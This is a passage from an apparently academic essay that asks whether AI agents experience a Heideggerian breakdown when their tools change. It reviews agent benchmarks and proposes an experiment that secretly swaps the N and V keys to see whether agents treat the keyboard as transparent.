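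So agents do have habits that outlast a change, and some agents recover from it, but this is not yet a breakdown in Heidegger's sense. The models in *ScrambleToolBench* had learned the names only minutes earlier and were still exploring, so their commands had hardly had a chance to withdraw from attention. Changing only how an interface looks doesn't test for such a breakdown either, because every command still works as before. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), three agents that click by coordinates lost only about 7% to 13% of their performance under visual noise.

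### A proposed test with two swapped keys

None of these studies disturbs a keyboard that an agent has practised with, but a future test could. An agent would fill in forms with the "type" command and see a screenshot after every field. Partway through, the harness would start swapping N and V without signalling the change, so that "night" arrives as "vight". Some agents would have had long training on this interface and others none. Half of each group would read about the swap beforehand, as Yamaguchi and Logan's typists did.

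The researchers would count the agent's errors, corrections and mentions of the keyboard in its reasoning, including when it types words without an N or a V. They would also change something irrelevant to typing, such as the clock in the corner of the screen. If agents mention the clock as often as the keys, they are only noticing that something has changed.

If routine can make the keyboard functionally transparent, the trained agents should hardly mention it before the swap, attend to it when the wrong letters appear, and mention it less again as they adjust. Those that have read about the swap should still make mistakes at first, because knowing about it doesn't change a routine. When the harness restores the keys, the agents should briefly write "vight" for "night", as typists were briefly slow on a key that had returned to its old place. This last prediction holds only if the agents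 are trained further during the test or have a record of recent commands that they tend to copy.

If the agent instead works out its commands explicitly each time, reading about the swap should be enough for it to send "vight" to produce "night" from the first word, with no errors on other letters and no after-effect. If the keys are like motor nerves to it, it should see the misspelling and retype the word repeatedly, perhaps blaming the form or its own spelling, without suspecting the keyboard. Those who think transparency requires a subject have no reason to predict one of these results over another.
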